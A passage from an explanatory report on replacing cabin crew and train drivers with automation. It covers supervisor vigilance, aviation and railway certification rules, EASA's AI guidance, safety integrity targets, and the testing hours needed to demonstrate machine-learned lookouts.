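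A supervisor also needs enough time to notice the problem, understand it and respond before the harm occurs. If that takes 20 seconds and the train will crash in eight, adding another supervisor does not help. Designers then need a faster automatic safeguard.

More information helps only if it shows people what they need to know. Washington's control centre had too many track alarms, and the Japanese dispatcher who restored power to a derailed train had too little information about it. A good display would show why the train had stopped, which sensors had failed and what the system planned to do next.

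Supervisors also need practice. For GoA2 drivers, Brandenburger and Naumann recommend compulsory periods of manual driving, frequent simulator training for disruptions, and group discussions of past incidents using anonymous recordings. Remote supervisors would probably need the same. JR Kyushu's attendants don't drive, so they have no driving skill to maintain, but they could rehearse emergency stops and evacuations.

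Railway companies could test how well people supervise their automated trains by staging faults without warning, in a simulator or on an empty train, and recording how often supervisors notice and how quickly they act. If supervisors almost never change the outcome, the company should judge the system's safety as though nobody were supervising it.

### What carries over to cabin crew

The findings on vigilance probably apply to anyone who watches aircraft cabins on a screen. A ground supervisor would also face overlapping alarms. If one person used the hypothetical monitoring system from the previous section to cover 100 aircraft on two-hour flights, about 50 flights would start each hour. The supervisor would receive 2.5 false alarms an hour and a genuine medical alarm about every five hours. If each alarm took six minutes to handle, there would be about a 24 per cent chance of another arriving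 in that time. A cardiac arrest would occupy the supervisor for much longer.

Müller's results may also apply to aircraft cabins. People who judge a cabin system by eye might excuse it for missing a passenger who collapsed quietly, because they too would have found that passenger hard to spot.

The fatigue results from driving simulators apply less well to crew who remain in the cabin. Cabin crew walk about, talk to passengers and do other work, so they are much less likely to face the monotony of watching a track for two hours. Automating their routine checks could remove some of that activity, though no study in this report has measured the effect.

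Cabin crew already depend on training for skills they hardly ever use. At the rough rate estimated earlier, one real emergency evacuation per 15 million flights, a crew member who worked 18,000 flights in a career would have about a one in 800 chance of experiencing one. Automation could hardly make practice on the job rarer, so any crew who stayed on board would still need regular drills.

Of the arguments drawn from automated trains, the one for calling a remote supervisor only when needed applies least well to aircraft cabins, because an aircraft in flight can't stop and wait for help. A supervisor who took over an automated cabin from the ground would still be unable to do physical work there.

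## What aviation regulators require before cabin crew could be reduced

Two sets of rules determine the number of cabin crew on an airliner. Certification rules require the manufacturer to show that people can get out of a full aircraft quickly with a stated number of crew. Operating rules set how many crew the airline must carry. To replace one crew member with a machine, an airline would have to satisfy both sets of rules, and neither provides for such a machine.

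### The evacuation demonstration

The main certification rule is paragraph 25.803 in both Europe and the United States. EASA's draft policy *Large Aeroplane Evacuation Certification Requirements* (2015) quotes the European text. If an aircraft has more than 44 passenger seats, a full load of passengers and the crew required by the operating rules must be able to reach the ground within 90 seconds "under simulated emergency conditions". The manufacturer must hold a real demonstration unless EASA accepts that combining analysis and testing would provide equivalent data.

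CustomsMobile, a website that reprints US regulations, lists some conditions for the US test. The organisers must hide which exits will work until the test starts. Participants may hear the normal safety briefing and advice to follow the crew's directions, but nobody may teach them the procedure. The test therefore measures how well the crew direct people who don't know where to go, and a machine replacing a crew member would also have to direct them.

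Passing a single evacuation demonstration would prove little about the machine's reliability. A system that failed in one evacuation out of ten would have a 90 per cent chance of passing. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails no more than once in 100 evacuations would take about 300 runs without a failure, each with a cabin full of volunteers. A single run is more informative about human crew, because regulators also control their training and accident records show how trained crew behave. The maker of a machine would have to provide comparable evidence in other ways, for example by opening doors thousands of times on a test rig and running the sensors in smoke.

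Paragraph 25.803 also requires, more broadly, that occupants be able to evacuate rapidly after a crash landing, even if the landing gear has collapsed and the aircraft may be on fire. EASA argued in the 2015 draft that an aircraft cannot meet this requirement if a floor-level exit has no crew nearby, because passengers might open the door into a fire.

On a single-aisle aircraft, one crew member can supervise a pair of doors, because from beside one door they can see the other and have a reasonable chance of stopping passengers who head for it. On a twin-aisle aircraft, cabin fittings can block the view, and passengers can reach the far door by several routes. EASA therefore wanted at least one crew member for each pair of floor-level exits on single-aisle aircraft and one for each floor-level exit on twin-aisle aircraft.

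A machine that replaced a crew member at a door would have to hold passengers back from an unsafe exit and let them through if the exit became safe, which a simple lock could not do safely.

EASA did not adopt the draft in that form. In its December 2015 conclusions, EASA reports that airline associations strongly objected to a crew member at every exit of a twin-aisle aircraft. They argued that EASA had no evidence of a safety case, that the cost would be huge and that European airlines would be at a disadvantage. Cabin crew associations supported the draft on safety grounds. The rewritten version, EASA's *Large Aeroplane Evacuation Certification Specifications* (2017), is non-binding. According to EASA's *Determination of the minimum required number of cabin crew on an aircraft*, the 2017 version clarifies that manufacturers must clearly state how many crew they assumed in their evacuation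 certification.

### How many crew an airline must carry

The EU operating rule, ORO.CC.100, requires at least the number of cabin crew given in the aircraft's certification documents, and never fewer than one for every 50 seats, or part of 50, on each deck. If documents from before July 2017 give no number, the airline may take the number for the version of the aircraft with the most seats and subtract one crew member for every full 50 seats its own cabin has below that maximum.

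In the US, 14 CFR 121.391 (FAA, 2012) requires two flight attendants for 51 to 100 seats and one more for each further 50 seats or part of 50. An airline that used more attendants in its evacuation demonstration than this formula requires must keep the extra ones, even in a cabin with fewer seats.

One of EASA's 2015 examples shows how far the results can differ. It is a twin-aisle aircraft with eight large exits, a maximum of 440 seats and nine crew. Suppose nine attendants took part in the demonstration and an airline installs only 300 seats.

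| Rule and paperwork | Minimum crew for 300 seats |
|---|---|
| US rule | 6 |
| EU rule, no certified number in the documents | 7 |
| EU rule, EASA has accepted eight crew for up to 400 seats | 8 |
| EU rule, documents give only the nine crew for 440 seats | 9 |

The same cabin could therefore fly with six crew in the United States but need up to nine in Europe. With six crew, at least two of the eight exits would have no dedicated attendant.

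EASA acknowledged in 2015 that the two systems needed harmonising. In comments on the rewritten draft, Airbus asked for the same crew minimums worldwide. EASA replied in its published responses that it was discussing this with other regulators and that ICAO was working on guidance. Until common rules exist, a manufacturer might persuade one regulator that its equipment can replace a crew member and still have to persuade the other.

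In Europe, the certification and operating rules also refer to each other. The evacuation demonstration uses the number of crew that the operating rules require, and the operating rules take that number from certification. Even if a manufacturer could evacuate 300 passengers in time with five crew and a machine, its European customers would still need six crew, because the minimum of one per 50 seats depends only on the number of seats. Going below six would require a change to the regulation or an exemption.

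Above that limit, the easiest legal way to reduce cabin crew through automation in Europe is probably a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing design. EASA can issue one with a lower crew number if the applicant shows that the cabin still meets the evacuation rules. In the example, this could in principle reduce the crew from nine to six. EASA's 2015 draft would have set the minimum at eight, so that every exit had a crew member. An applicant who wanted six could argue that equipment supervised the other two exits. Nothing in the draft suggests that EASA would accept this, but it did allow applicants to justify unusual designs, such as VIP aircraft with few seats.

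### When airlines may already carry fewer crew

*Commission Regulation (EU) No 965/2012* (2012), in its February 2015 text, already allows an airline to go below the minimum number of cabin crew while the aircraft is parked and not refuelling, or in unforeseen circumstances if fewer passengers travel. In the second case, the airline must report to the authority after the flight. There must still be one crew member for every 50 passengers on each deck, and the airline's procedures must ensure an equivalent level of safety, particularly in an evacuation.

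When passengers stay on board during a stop, US rules let an airline reduce its flight attendants to half the normal number, rounded down but never below one. The engines must be off and at least one floor-level exit must be open. The airline may also substitute other people trained in the evacuation procedures.

All these exceptions depend on lower risk or fewer passengers, not on better equipment. They could still be models for automation, because regulators would need a rule for when a machine breaks down before departure. If the machine counted as one of six crew members on a 300-seat aircraft, an airline might handle the fault as it would a crew member's illness, and carry at most 250 passengers with the remaining five.

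US law lets equipment replace one kind of crew member, the navigator. Outside the 48 contiguous states, an airliner that would go more than an hour without a reliable position fix must carry either a navigator or an approved means of navigation that the pilots can use from their seats. This substitution was easier to approve than a cabin machine would be, because a navigator's main task was to determine the aircraft's position, and engineers could check the equipment's reading against the true position. Cabin crew have many tasks, and engineers have no comparable way to measure some of them, such as calming a frightened passenger.

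### What an applicant would have to show

In the United States, an airline that wanted to replace a required crew member with equipment at a door would need an exemption from section 121.391 or a change to it, unless the attendant exceeded the legal minimum. It would also have to repeat part of the evacuation test. LegalFix's *Section 121.291* reproduces the rule, which requires a partial demonstration when an airline changes the number, location or emergency duties of its required flight attendants.

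An older FAA proposal on partial demonstrations included deploying half of the slides within 15 seconds. The FAA would have chosen the attendants at random, and nobody could have coached them just before the test. A fair equivalent for a machine would be choosing an aircraft at random from the fleet, so engineers could not specially prepare one unit.

Under FAA policy, the training that a manufacturer gives the crew for the full demonstration is the baseline for comparing every airline's evacuation training on that aircraft. If a machine took part, regulators would probably need a similar baseline for its software version, sensors and maintenance. The remaining crew would also need training to work beside it and to respond if it stopped.

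The equipment would then have to be certified as part of the aircraft. Its maker would have to show what happens if it loses power, if a sensor fails or if a crash damages it. This would include whether the failed equipment would block the door, and whether a crew member from the next exit could get there and take over in time.

A machine that operated the exits perfectly would still not cover a crew member's other duties. EU law requires airlines to consider factors besides evacuation when they set crew numbers, such as the type and duration of the flight. Under Regulation 965/2012, every crew member must train each year in first aid and security and practise operating each type of exit. At least every three years, they must also open the exits, extinguish a realistic cabin fire and wear breathing equipment in simulated smoke. Crew must be at least 18 and medically fit, so the regulation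 was clearly written for human crew.

To cover these duties, an applicant could either build equipment that fights fires and treats passengers, which is far beyond the current prototypes, or show that the remaining crew can do the extra work. The second option is more plausible on a short flight than in the middle of an ocean, where one crew member might be fighting a battery fire while another gives chest compressions.

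A recent decision about pilots suggests how much proof EASA would want. Aircraft manufacturers had proposed letting one pilot stay at the controls during the cruise on long flights while the other rested. EASA concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The unresolved problems included the lone pilot falling ill or asleep, and the time the resting pilot would need to become fully alert after waking. The burden of proof was on those who wanted the change, and an applicant for fewer cabin crew should expect the same. That applicant would have a harder case in one respect, because the missing crew member, unlike the resting pilot, would not be on board.

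### EASA's unfinished rules on AI

A system that recognises fire through a window, or detects that passengers are confused, would almost certainly use machine learning, which aviation has no settled rules for certifying. EASA has published three texts on the subject and plans a fourth.

| Text | Date | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Levels 1 and 2 | Guidance, not binding |
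| Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | November 2025 | Levels 1 and 2 | Proposal |
| Second proposal | Planned for 2026 | Links the general framework to existing aviation rules | Not in EASA's September 2026 list of recent work |
| Concept Paper, proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Adds Level 3 | Draft, not binding |

AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes NPA 2025-07 as EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI. The proposal covers "AI-based assistance and AI-human teaming", and EASA gave the public three months to comment. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA plans a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. Without that step, the framework would not bind manufacturers and airlines.

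The proposals follow from the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that these requirements apply through aviation's own safety rules. According to EASA, NPA 2025-07 is meant first for the areas of aviation identified in Article 108 and could later extend to others. Even when complete, the framework would only set out how to approve an AI system. It would not by itself change the crew requirements in ORO.CC.100, so an airline with an approved cabin system would still need the same number of crew.

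EASA describes proposed Issue 03 as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. It adds guidance on Level 3, reinforcement learning (software that learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (software that uses explicit rules and logic). It is the most relevant text for a cabin with no crew, but EASA calls it a means of "exploration", and applicants cannot yet certify a system against it.

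Regulators can also set requirements for a single project, called special conditions, when an aircraft has a new feature that the existing specifications don't cover. The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* takes this approach and draws on EASA's first guidance for Level 1. Before the general rules are ready, a supplier could therefore seek approval for a camera that alerts the crew, but it would have to negotiate the details with the regulator for each project.

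### Learning assurance

EASA calls the evidence behind a machine-learned system "learning assurance". Because such a system learns its behaviour from examples, the evidence has to cover the data and training process as well as the finished software.

According to EASA's statements in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, NPA 2025-07 would require developers to define the conditions in which the AI system will operate and show that their data represent those conditions. They would also have to trace where the data came from and keep the training and test sets independent. After approval, organisations would monitor the system with measurable indicators and keep records for investigators. The system could not keep learning in service, so developers would have to retrain it separately and introduce each new version through a controlled process.

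Current cabin research would fall short of these requirements in some ways. In the Monocab study, Wermuth and colleagues used the same recordings to choose their models and to score them, so the study would not meet a requirement for independent data. A cabin supplier would also need images of many different passengers, seats and lighting conditions, as well as rare emergencies. Actors could stage some of these emergencies, but the supplier would have to show that staged panic resembles real panic closely enough.

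*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA wants evidence that there are no safety gaps anywhere in the operational design domain, the conditions for which the system is approved. One method EASA suggests is to divide these conditions into small boxes and check the data and the system's behaviour in each. This quickly becomes very difficult as the number of factors grows. If a cabin camera's performance depended on eight factors, such as light, smoke and crowding, and engineers divided each into five ranges, they would have 390,625 boxes to check, or about 244 million with twelve factors.

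*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that testing cannot cover every possible input. Researchers therefore also try to prove mathematically how a network will behave, and have used a program called Reluplex to prove ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Those networks work with a few numbers, such as the distance and direction of another aircraft, so engineers can specify exactly what the networks should do. A cabin camera produces millions of pixels, and nobody can specify in terms of pixels what a passenger in trouble looks like. Mathematical proof could help with a program that uses a few sensor readings to choose exits, but it is much less likely to work for the software that interprets the camera images.

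### Human oversight of a machine at the door

EASA's September 2026 paper calls for a workable human role, including training, clear responsibility, alerts, and the ability to override the system and recover from its errors. For advanced automation, it suggests regulators ask who remains responsible for each decision. For a machine at a cabin door, the responsible party could be the captain, the nearest crew member, the airline or the manufacturer.

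If one machine worked beside several crew members, its maker might classify it as Level 2 because a person could override it. That classification would be reasonable for most of the flight. But during an evacuation, the nearest crew member would be busy at another door and might be unable to see the machine through the crowd, so the machine would in effect operate at Level 3.

EASA also told Halldale that it would at first limit how critical an AI system's function could be. A camera that draws the crew's attention to smoke would probably fall within that limit, since the crew would still be checking for fire by sight and smell. A system that replaced a crew member at an exit would probably exceed it, because its failure could trap passengers.

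The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants humans to remain "the sole decision-making authority" and calls systems whose reasoning nobody can follow unsuitable for safety-critical work. Its members' jobs are at stake, but EASA has a similar concern about responsibility. Applied strictly, the association's position would rule out a machine that chose exits without human approval, which would leave passengers waiting at a door if the people who had to decide were unconscious.

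In a 2024 paper, EASA said it aimed to implement Level 2 around 2035 and did not expect autonomous systems in commercial aviation until after 2050. AI has improved quickly since then, so the forecast may be too cautious about what the software can do. But the time needed to write rules, collect evidence and fit equipment to aircraft depends much less on progress in AI.

### The FAA's position on AI

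The FAA wants developers to work within existing aviation safety requirements. In its principles, it also distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that continues to learn, because the two need different safety assurance methods. NPA 2025-07 would go further and prohibit AI from learning in service.

The FAA also warns developers not to personify AI. They should treat it as a tool and make clear who is responsible for it. This makes it harder to argue that a machine could count as a flight attendant. An airline would have a better chance arguing that the remaining attendants, with better tools, could provide the same level of safety. It would then have to prove this in a demonstration with those attendants.

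### The call for one attendant per door

The current dispute in the United States is about adding crew. In 2026 the flight attendants' union AFA-CWA was pressing for a federal requirement of at least one attendant per door on twin-aisle (widebody) aircraft. View from the Wing cites American Airlines' Boeing 787-9P, which has eight exit doors but a certified minimum of seven attendants. The union argues that without an attendant at each door, passengers may open one they shouldn't or take their bags with them.

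EASA made much the same argument about twin-aisle aircraft in 2015, but neither the union's argument nor EASA's draft measures how many injuries an extra attendant would prevent.

View from the Wing replies that communication, training, baggage, blocked exits, and smoke and fire cause more trouble than the number of attendants, and accuses the union of wanting more dues. The blog also cites the FAA's review, which did not find current staffing inadequate. The review is a fair objection to the claim of a proven shortage, but it could easily have missed a modest benefit from an eighth attendant. Galea and colleagues' tentative results for wide-bodied aircraft don't settle the question either.

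A per-door rule may have less practical effect than either side suggests. According to View from the Wing, American normally carries more than seven attendants on this aircraft, and the lower minimum mainly allows a flight to leave when an attendant is ill. The rule would therefore matter mostly on those days.

The rule would matter more for automation, because it would stop an airline from using a machine instead of an attendant to cover the eighth door. Without the rule, an aircraft flying with seven attendants would be a good place to test such a machine. It could monitor the door that has no attendant and advise the nearest attendant, and the airline could collect evidence without removing anyone from the crew.

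## What railway regulators require before a driver can be removed

A European railway company that wants to run trains without drivers must show that the resulting risk is acceptable, but it can choose how to show this. The main US rule instead requires at least two crew members on most trains, and a company has to justify having fewer.

### The approval process in the EU

Tagiew and Balaji set out the process for main-line trains. Article 21 of the EU's Interoperability Directive lists four conditions for a new vehicle. The vehicle's subsystems must meet the directive's essential requirements and be compatible with each other, the manufacturer must integrate them safely, and the vehicle itself must suit the network. Cameras and software that watch the track would belong to the on-board control-command and signalling subsystem, the equipment that keeps a train safe and controls its movements.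 The EU's technical specification for that subsystem requires a risk assessment under the common safety method.

This method comes from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013). Under its August 2015 text, the company proposing a change first judges whether the change is significant. It considers the worst credible result of a failure, how new and complex the change is, and whether it could monitor and reverse the change. If a change affects safety but the company judges it not significant, the company only has to document its reasons for that judgment. Removing the driver from trains on open track would be significant by almost any of these criteria.

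The company must then define the system, record every reasonably foreseeable hazard and show that each risk is acceptable. An independent assessment body checks this work and writes a report. Finally, the company declares in writing that it has controlled all the identified hazards to an acceptable level.

The company has considerable freedom. The assessors cannot tell it which method to use for accepting a risk, and it can reject their conclusions if it documents why. The national safety authority can demand extra checks only if it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. This limit avoids duplicate work when the equipment is familiar, but with machine-learned perception, the process would depend heavily on how well the assessors understood machine learning.

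### Three ways to accept a risk

The regulation allows a company to use one or more of three principles.

| Principle | What the company must show | Prospects for a machine-learned lookout |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | It follows recognised rules that control the hazard | No established rules yet |
| Reference system | The risk is no higher than with a similar system already proven in use | Possible if a driver can count as the similar system |
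| Explicit risk estimation | The estimated risk meets a criterion based on EU or national rules | Possible in principle, but needs a huge amount of evidence |

Following a code of practice is the simplest option, because the company does not have to analyse the risk any further. A company may use a less widely recognised code if it can justify it to the assessors. But DIN, the German standards body and a partner of Fraunhofer IKS in the *safe.trAIn* project, reported in September 2025 that there were no concrete standards or established development processes for AI-based perception on railways. The project produced two specifications, one defining AI terms for railways and the other covering how to describe a system's operating conditions. Neither subject determines how often a camera may miss a person, so these documents could hardly control that hazard by themselves.

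Explicit estimation sets numerical targets for failures of technical systems. If a failure could lead directly to an accident that kills a very small number of people, the company need not reduce the risk further once it shows that the failure occurs no more than once in 10 million operating hours. For an accident with many victims, the figure is once in a billion hours. A lookout's failure to detect a pedestrian would probably fall under the first target, and its failure to detect a lorry on a level crossing under the second, because the collision could derail a full train.

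Drivers do not have to meet these targets, because the regulation's definition of a technical system excludes human operators and their actions. An applicant therefore has a strong incentive to compare the machine with a driver rather than with the targets.

### The driver as a reference system

Tagiew and Balaji argue that the regulation permits this comparison. Their argument can be broken down into these steps:

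1. A reference system is one that has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval.
2. A human driver can be such a system.
3. The camera-based system has functions similar to the driver's.
4. It has similar interfaces.
5. It works under similar operational and environmental conditions.
6. Safety records or safety analyses show how well drivers perform.
7. If the machine performs at least as well, the risks that the comparison covers are therefore acceptable.

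They state that their paper is not an official position of the German Federal Railway Authority.

The second step is more plausible than it may sound because the regulation uses "system" more broadly than "technical system", and a system's description must include its human elements where relevant. However, the driven railway has proved acceptably safe as a whole, and the driver's safety record cannot be separated from the signalling, fences, rulebook and colleagues that also prevent accidents. A company that removed the driver and also cut the number of signallers could not rely on the railway's record without further evidence.

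Tagiew and Balaji point out that the regulation requires similar functions, not identical ones. A company can list what the driver does and replace only a limited set of functions, above all detecting objects and deciding which are obstacles. They report that about 69 per cent of drivers' tasks involve visual perception. This approach is reasonable for the lookout. But the regulation accepts only the risks from hazards that the reference system covers, so a successful comparison would justify replacing the lookout but not removing the driver. The company would need a separate argument for every other task, including any that nobody had listed, like the ones researchers found on the Helsinki Metro.

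The argument that the interfaces are similar is weaker. Tagiew and Balaji report a consensus that an ordinary colour camera is similar to the human eye, and say that the outputs are obviously similar. If they are right, a system with such cameras would need only a "rather simple" comparison with a driver for each function.

A small test suggests that a camera may not give an automated system the equivalent of a driver's view. H, McD and colleagues (2025), in *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation*, photographed green signals on British main lines from 400 metres away with high-resolution cameras. Software trained on a public set of German railway images failed to detect them. British drivers are supposed to be able to see a signal for four to eight seconds before passing it, or from 220 to 440 metres away at 125 miles per hour (about 200 kilometres per hour). The researchers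 call their test a minimal check, and the German images were not designed for recognising distant signals, so better training might solve the problem.

Drivers also use their memory. For *Insights from Railway Professionals*, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025) interviewed eight people in the British rail industry. Two explained that a driver has to know, kilometres in advance, where the signals and level crossings are and how fast to enter each station. Learning a new route takes weeks or months of riding in the cab, followed by an exam. A digital map could supply much of this knowledge, but the comparison would then have to cover the map and its errors as well as the camera.

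The regulation also defines interfaces to include every point where different organisations work together to manage a risk, not just sensors and brake commands. A driver who reports a broken fence to a signaller is helping the railway control a hazard, and a camera connected only to the brakes would not make that report.

A system that relied on a lidar might not qualify for the simple comparison, because a lidar is not much like an eye. The applicant would then have to show an equal level of safety through another reference system or one of the other two principles. A camera alone could therefore be easier to approve than a camera with a lidar, even though the lidar might make the train safer at night. The applicant could perhaps avoid this difficulty by showing that the camera passes the comparison on its own and treating the lidar as an extra safety measure.

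The evidence about drivers is also limited. Tagiew and Balaji acknowledge that measurements from other countries may not reflect similar conditions. They regard accident and incident records, which are rarely public, as the most realistic evidence. The German project ATO-Risk has published error probabilities for obstacle detection, but calculated them using human reliability analysis, a theoretical method that Tagiew and Balaji describe as the least realistic.

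The argument justifies comparing a machine with a driver at detecting obstacles, provided that somebody first measures how often drivers miss them, but it does not justify running trains with nobody in the cab.

### Integrity levels and software standards

The safety integrity levels (SIL) introduced earlier set similar limits for single functions. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give the tolerable rate for each level.

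| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 10⁻⁵ | One in 100,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | Below 10⁻⁶ | One in 1 million hours |
| SIL 3 | Below 10⁻⁷ | One in 10 million hours |
| SIL 4 | Below 10⁻⁸ | One in 100 million hours |

The regulation's target for accidents with few victims is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. The target for accidents with many victims is ten times stricter than the upper limit of SIL 4.

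These levels require companies to do more than meet a target rate. A worn relay may fail at any time, but a software error causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. The regulation calls this a systematic failure and requires companies to control it through quality processes from recognised standards. For conventional software, engineers specify what the program must do, write the code, test it against the specification and measure how much of the code the tests have run.

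Code coverage means little for a neural network. A network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, so a single photograph can run nearly all of its code. Its behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training, and no test of the code can show whether the network will detect a person in a dark coat. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues cite an international technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which recognises that code coverage does not apply to such models. H and colleagues cite earlier research that found Europe's railway standards offer no concrete path to approval for machine learning in train control.

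Mathematicians can prove some things about a neural network, but these are narrower than what a railway needs. For example, a robustness certificate for an image *x* gives a number *c* such that the network's answer stays the same for every altered image *x* + *δ* whose change has size ‖*δ*‖ less than *c*. Engineers can obtain such a number by limiting the network's Lipschitz constant *K*, which is the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. Suppose the score for "person" exceeds the next-highest score by *m*, and each score has the constant *K*. Changing the image can reduce that lead by at most 2*K*‖*δ*‖, so *c* = *m*/(2*K*).

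With a lead of 0.6 and a constant of 1, *c* is 0.3. A one-megapixel colour image has three million brightness values, which can be scaled to run from 0 to 1. The size of a change to the image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in these values. If every value rises by 1/255, the smallest step a typical camera image can record, the size of the change is about 6.8, more than 20 times what the certificate covers. Fog changes an image far more than that. Such certificates help against someone who makes tiny alterations to deceive the model, but they provide little assurance about bad weather.

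### Thirty million hours without a failure

A company could try to avoid these problems by running the system and counting its failures. If dangerous failures happen at random at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below *λ*, the company needs this chance to be no more than 5 per cent. That requires at least ln 20/*λ* hours, or about 3/*λ*, without a dangerous failure.

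Demonstrating a failure rate of one in 10 million hours takes about 30 million hours without a failure. One train running day and night would need about 3,400 years to reach that total. The table below assumes a fleet of 226 trains, the number ordered for Copenhagen's S-Bane, each running 15 hours a day.

| Rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 226 trains |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 3 months |
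| One in 10 million hours | 30 million | 24 years |
| One in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 2,400 years |

A single failure would raise the total from 30 million hours to about 47 million. If engineers retrained the software to correct the fault, they might have to start counting again, because the new version could behave differently.

Most of those hours would also barely test the lookout, because the track would be clear. Staged tests are more efficient. In the earlier hypothetical example, a train met an obstacle once in 1,000 hours. To fail only once in 10 million hours, the lookout could miss no more than one obstacle in 10,000, and about 30,000 encounters without a miss would show this. Staging each encounter with a real train and a mannequin would still be an enormous programme. Simulation could provide enough encounters, and *safe.trAIn* built a virtual test field for this purpose,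 but the company would have to show that the simulated obstacles are as hard to detect as real ones.

Comparing the machine with a driver could greatly reduce the number of tests. If drivers miss one obstacle in 100, about 300 encounters without a miss would show, with the same confidence, that the machine is no worse. A railway company could run those in a few weeks. But 300 tests of a mannequin on straight track in daylight would not show how well the machine detects children at dusk. Each further combination of obstacle and conditions would need its own tests.

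### Alternatives to long testing

Nobody can run 30 million hours of tests before opening a line, so engineers use other methods to reduce how much they have to demonstrate.

A railway company can restrict the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system may run. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give an example from welding inspection, where experts specified the image brightness, rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to 5 millimetres. A railway would need equally measurable limits for rain, light, speed and track. The German specification DIN DKE SPEC 99004, whose development Fraunhofer IKS led, provides a procedure for setting them. Workers can position a weld correctly before photographing it, but a train may run into fog halfway through a journey. The company would then need a safe response, such as continuing at walking pace or handing over to a remote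 driver.

Hunter and colleagues object that an operational design domain is built around what a system can handle, and that the number of combinations to check grows too quickly. They would first list the hazards on a particular route, then require any system used there to cope with all of them. On this basis they propose route-specific automation, similar to how drivers learn each line.

One proposal uses "milestones", which are cues along the route, such as the edge of a platform, that trigger the system's change from cruising to approaching a station. Researchers tested the idea in 25 simulated runs to Newcastle. While cruising, a model that gave more weight to whichever information mattered at each stage predicted the correct control input about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 65 to 75 per cent for one that treated all information equally. Adding previous inputs raised accuracy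 to about 90 per cent. Those rates are far too low for a safety function, and the weights had been chosen by a railway professional who knew the route. Approving one route at a time is still attractive because a company could survey every crossing and curve, but it would have to repeat much of this work for each new line.

The regulation also allows a less demanding target if the company can show that an independent barrier outside the system provides the same level of safety. Suppose a simple lidar check, without a neural network, catches 99 of every 100 obstacles that the camera misses. The camera could then be allowed to fail once in 100,000 hours, and the testing would shrink from 30 million hours to 300,000. However, the company would have to prove that fog does not stop both sensors from detecting obstacles.

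Runtime monitors check the perception system while the train is moving. They check for unfamiliar objects, as the PROWL method does, or for images unlike the training data. If a monitor raises a warning, the train can slow down or call for help. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues want software to assess and validate the AI continuously without human intervention. This would save a lot of work, but it is hard to reconcile with the EU's approval process. Retraining a model is a change to the railway, so a person at the company would first have to judge whether it is significant. The company must also count recent changes it considered insignificant, which prevents it from replacing a driver through a series of small updates that nobody assesses.

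Companies can also build the safety case in stages. A train might first run with its software in shadow mode, then drive itself in depots, and later carry passengers on one fenced branch line. Each stage provides evidence for the next, but only for the speeds and conditions it covered.

### The *safe.trAIn* safety case

*Safe.trAIn* ran until March 2025 and combined several of these methods for a driverless regional train. Fraunhofer IKS organised the safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that starts with a claim such as "the train detects people in time" and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. The researchers listed known weaknesses of AI, such as wrong labels in the training data, and chose a way to measure each. An assessor could then see which claim would fail if a measurement turned out badly.

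The participating TÜVs, German inspection companies that often act as independent assessors, reviewed the concept. Their review was useful preparation, but they did not approve a train for service. The diagram makes missing evidence easier to find, but a company must still decide how good each measurement has to be. Without an agreed figure for how often drivers miss obstacles, that decision remains a matter of judgement.

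### What railway staff think of the assumptions

Hunter and colleagues used their interviews to examine three common assumptions: that automation developed for cars will work on trains, that railways are ready for it, and that the industry can measure safety well enough to judge automation. Everyone they interviewed thought driving a train was fundamentally different from driving a car. The interviewees showed little desire to remove drivers but liked the idea of technology that helps drivers, particularly with reading signals.

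ASLEF, the drivers' union, helped select the eight participants, so the participants' doubts about removing drivers are unsurprising. The group is also too small to represent the industry. Their answers about measuring safety are more informative, because they describe how the industry already works. Drivers and route designers tended to consider a line safe if it had run for a long time with few casualties. Two people who had worked on new lines said that designers follow guidelines from earlier routes, and that the industry updates these guidelines after accidents.

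The "proven in use" requirement in EU law has the same weakness, because it favours what already exists. The first machine-learned lookout will have no earlier machine as a reference, which is another reason its developers want to compare it with a driver.

One union safety official pointed out that if a train does not run, some of its passengers will travel by car, which is more dangerous. This favours automation where drivers are scarce, and Fraunhofer IKS expects a shortage of them. If a very strict standard kept driverless trains out of service and there were too few drivers to run the timetable, the standard could lead to more deaths on the roads than it prevented on the railway. The effect would depend on how many trains the company cancelled and how many passengers had a car. Common safety method assessments cover only risk on the railway.

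### The EU's AI Act and railways

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues expect many railway uses of AI to count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act and so face demanding requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight. For main-line trains, these requirements apply indirectly, much as they do in aviation. Article 106 of the Act amends the Interoperability Directive to require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future railway rules on AI safety components.

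The Act will therefore affect driverless trains mainly through later versions of the technical specifications. It does not set a tolerable failure rate or determine whether a driver can be a reference system. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues conclude that current laws and standards, even taken together, do not give clear guidance for safety-critical AI on railways. DIN's account of the missing standards supports this conclusion.

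Human oversight may be the hardest of these requirements to meet on a train with nobody on board, because a remote supervisor may have too little time to act.

### Why driverless metros are a poor precedent

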